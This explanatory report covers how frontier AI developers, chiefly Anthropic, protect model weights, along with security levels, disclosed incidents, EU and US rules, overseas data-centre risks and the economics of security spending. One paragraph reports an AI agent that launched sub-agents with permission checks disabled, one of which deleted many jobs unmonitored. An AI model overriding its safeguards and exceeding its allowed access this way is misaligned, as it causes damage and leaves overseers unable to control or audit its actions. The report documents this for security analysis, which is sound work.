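Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not secure a more capable model in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Its current policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally, but it does promise to delay a model able to automate AI research either if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk, or if all its competitors have stronger protections.

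Under the same policy, states that accept a credible safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. An international agreement could therefore lower the level of security a developer needs, but it would also leave the weights exposed if one side cheated.

Anthropic publishes goals for itself, which it can revise. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. Anthropic thinks AI might automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, so the models that most need protection may arrive before the improvements are complete.

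Research on networks with no outside connection has gone more slowly. Anthropic planned to finish a first study by 15 May 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, but postponed it to 30 September to free people for ordinary improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was measuring how much they slowed its work, but it had not focused on the physical security they would need. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, consistent with RAND's view that running finished models in isolation is easier than training them that way.

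Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether its risk reports are adequate. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has also been able to request one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works. The evaluator METR assessed the substance of one report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the automation of research and does not test how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

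The August report lists ten security controls, including egress limits, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions keep useful information from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from knowing which controls work fully.

### How secure developers are now

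Few outsiders have estimated AI companies' security levels. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that some very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate because companies do not publish their levels. The estimate is now 18 months old. If the leaders have kept improving their security, they are probably around SL3, which is too low to stop states.

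Anthropic's statement that nobody can stop the most capable states is consistent with this estimate. But Anthropic knows its own defences better than its competitors', and it has some interest in saying that no competitor is better defended.

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed show how protections fail. In April 2026 an outside tip revealed that contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to obtain an access key. This is probably the supplier breach involving Mythos described earlier. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but the contractors had already had access to the Mythos Preview model for about two weeks.

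The other incident involved an AI agent working for an employee on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was not monitoring any of these agents and found out only because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. An attacker who redirected such an agent might have caused the same damage deliberately.

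Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. The company uses a growing number of data centres and cloud providers, some with weaker security than others, and better AI helps attackers. Every measure that makes distillation harder also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Legal duties to protect models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The duty covers American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU.

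The Act does not define "adequate". Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to naming the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Each developer decides which others to add based on what its models can do, so it sets part of its own target, which it must then meet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

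The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Guarding a model has little point when thieves can download a better one. As a result, each strong open-weight release, from China or elsewhere, exempts some closed models from the commitment, including ones that a company would still not want stolen.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum for that protection, so a developer could comply by promising very little and doing it. Falling short of a promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

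Anthropic (2026) has proposed new AI rules that would count any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts only thefts that lead to death or injury.

The US government can also set conditions as a customer. Cloud services that host federal systems must pass FedRAMP, an approval programme based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. In the 2026 defence authorisation law, Congress told the Department of Defense to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and add them to its contract rules. NIST's draft on AI data centres is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says the final version may enter federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

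| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Outcome or policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | An outcome, loosely defined |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Naming the attackers to stop, then stopping them | An outcome, partly chosen by the developer |
| SB 53 | Large developers covered by California law | Publishing and following a policy on unreleased weights | A published policy |
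| FedRAMP | Cloud services that host federal systems | Controls from SP 800-53 | Specified measures |

### Critical infrastructure status

Governments give critical infrastructure, such as power and water, extra help against attacks and usually impose extra duties on it. Britain classed data centres as critical infrastructure in September 2024. The law firm A&O Shearman's overview, *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, says British operators now get priority access to the security agencies when dealing with serious incidents. A bill introduced in November 2025 would add legal duties for sites of at least 1 megawatt.

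The EU's NIS 2 directive requires data-centre operators to manage their security risks, and senior managers can be personally liable if the operator fails to do so. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed banning operators from using equipment from high-risk suppliers in their key systems, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Critical infrastructure laws also cover data centres in Australia and, since January 2026, in Hong Kong. Singapore has so far relied on guidance. In China, authorities decide which systems count as critical information infrastructure, and the operators of those systems must assess their security every year and carry out background checks on key staff.

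These laws mostly aim to keep services running. A spy could copy a tenant's model without interrupting service, so an operator might meet most of its duties and still fail to stop the theft. A&O Shearman adds that operators cannot pass these duties on to their tenants. Such a law may therefore make a building's owner responsible even when an AI company renting space there decides who can access the model's weights.

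Data centres are not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the United States recognises. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, argues that as a result no federal agency is responsible for studying new threats to them or leading the response to an attack. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. FedRAMP's physical security rules protect federal systems and do not cover most private infrastructure.

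The think tank wants a 17th critical-infrastructure sector for the largest AI sites. It would cover sites that add more than 100 megawatts of new demand, the threshold in a 2025 executive order on permits. That is enough for about 70,000 H100 chips, by the estimate used earlier. One agency would lead the sector, set minimum standards and run joint exercises with the agencies for water and power. Those exercises could help because a data-centre owner can't fix a weakness at the local utility. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water.

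A new sector might change less than the American Security Project hopes. Information technology and communications are already sectors, both led by CISA, so data centres are not entirely outside the system. Anthropic suggested in an older post, *Frontier model security*, that AI developers could become a special part of the information technology sector. Sector status also gives an agency little power to order improvements unless Congress passes a law. Water has been a sector for many years, yet in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew cybersecurity requirements for water systems after several states and industry groups sued.

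Companies can exchange warnings without any official status. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an arrangement for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share threat information. xAI is not a member. Sharing information with the government is legally riskier for companies without protection from lawsuits. The law that gave them this protection lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026.

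### What others can reach at sites abroad

Developers place copies of their models in other countries because users get faster answers from nearby chips. Training depends much less on location, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a Brookings paper from a project that Google's charitable arm supports. A developer can therefore keep its research and unreleased models at home and send abroad only models that it already sells.

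The host government has the most access to a computing site. Its laws may let it compel the operator to hand over data or change how the site works, even if the country is an ally. It also controls permits and may control the electricity supply. If a developer depended on chips in one country, that government could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and moving the chips would be slow and expensive.

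Europeans have a similar concern about American companies, because US law can require a cloud provider to produce data it stores abroad. Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud services. Luxembourg hosts "data embassies", whose contents stay under another country's law. Such an arrangement could protect model weights from a local court order, but not from a technician with physical access to the hardware.

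The site owner's access depends on the lease. An American cloud company that runs its own building abroad can choose its administrators and guards, while a developer that rents space from a local landlord depends on the landlord's staff and contractors. Brookings therefore treats ownership, workload, and the host country's alignment with the United States as central to the risk. Its paper, the first in a series, does not yet estimate how likely these threats are.

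In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn about colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building and may be only inches apart. They report that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of its computing capacity. Landlords rarely reveal who their tenants are, and American and Chinese companies are competing for the same scarce space in Southeast Asia. A neighbour with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component.

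Shah and Feldman suggest that an American company might be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Such proximity is unlikely for the largest training runs, which need whole buildings. It is more plausible at a site that serves a finished model from a few racks, which still hold the complete weights. Shah and Feldman do not cite a case of a tenant stealing a model this way.

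Exporting countries can set conditions before AI chips are shipped. Since October 2024, the US Commerce Department has been able to approve foreign data centres to receive chips without a licence for each shipment, after reviewing their physical security and who can log in. In November 2025, it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

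The department has dropped or shelved other conditions. A January 2025 rule would have restricted where companies could store weights and required them to use servers separate from those of other companies. Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead, along with a proposal to make cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train models. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a ban on selling Chinese equipment for American data centres, to avoid antagonising Beijing.

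An exporter can refuse to send more chips, but it can't stop a host government from seizing those already delivered or an enemy from attacking the building that holds them. Iran has already struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. No American law defines what the US government owes to privately owned AI sites abroad, according to the American Security Project, so their owners cannot count on military protection.

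### Who pays, and why companies may spend too little

Developers and data-centre operators pay for most security themselves and pass on what costs they can. A&O Shearman reports that their contracts increasingly specify who pays when a new law requires changes and how the parties will approve the budget. A large cloud company can sometimes change its terms without its customers' agreement, so smaller customers may have to pay for measures they did not choose.

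The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030, compared with an extra $500 billion on computing. It bases the $2 billion on a property adviser's guide to construction costs, but equipment is probably the cheaper part of strong security. If ten developers each lost $210 million of computing time a year, the amount estimated earlier for the Ohio cluster, they would together lose $2.1 billion a year.

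A developer has to weigh that expense against its own expected loss. Suppose the $210 million would cut the yearly chance of a state stealing the Ohio model from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion. The expected saving is

0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million a year,

so the company would decide against the measures. If the theft would cost the whole country $10 billion, the expected saving is

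0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million a year,

and the country would want the company to go ahead. These losses are invented, but it is plausible that the country would lose much more than the company. The company would still have its model and its customers, and a foreign intelligence service would not compete with it for sales.

Fines could narrow the gap if they were large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than $210 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A company would still discount that figure for the chance that regulators never find the weakness.

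Competition makes the problem worse. Anthropic says it no longer promises to adopt the strictest measures on its own because it fears falling behind less careful rivals. It has also acknowledged that it can be tempting to give security less priority when everything is going well. Customers can't easily reward the more careful company, because they see only published policies and redacted reports, and learn about breaches late or never.

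In *Security*, Thiergart proposed rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Faster construction might well be worth more to a developer than a cash grant, but the site's neighbours and other electricity users would bear some of the burden. Like Nevo, Thiergart proposed that intelligence agencies test developers' defences, so taxpayers would pay for part of the work. Anthropic would prefer governments or independent bodies to hold all leading developers to the same standard. Then no American company would fall behind another by complying, although they might still worry about rivals in countries that did not enforce the standard.
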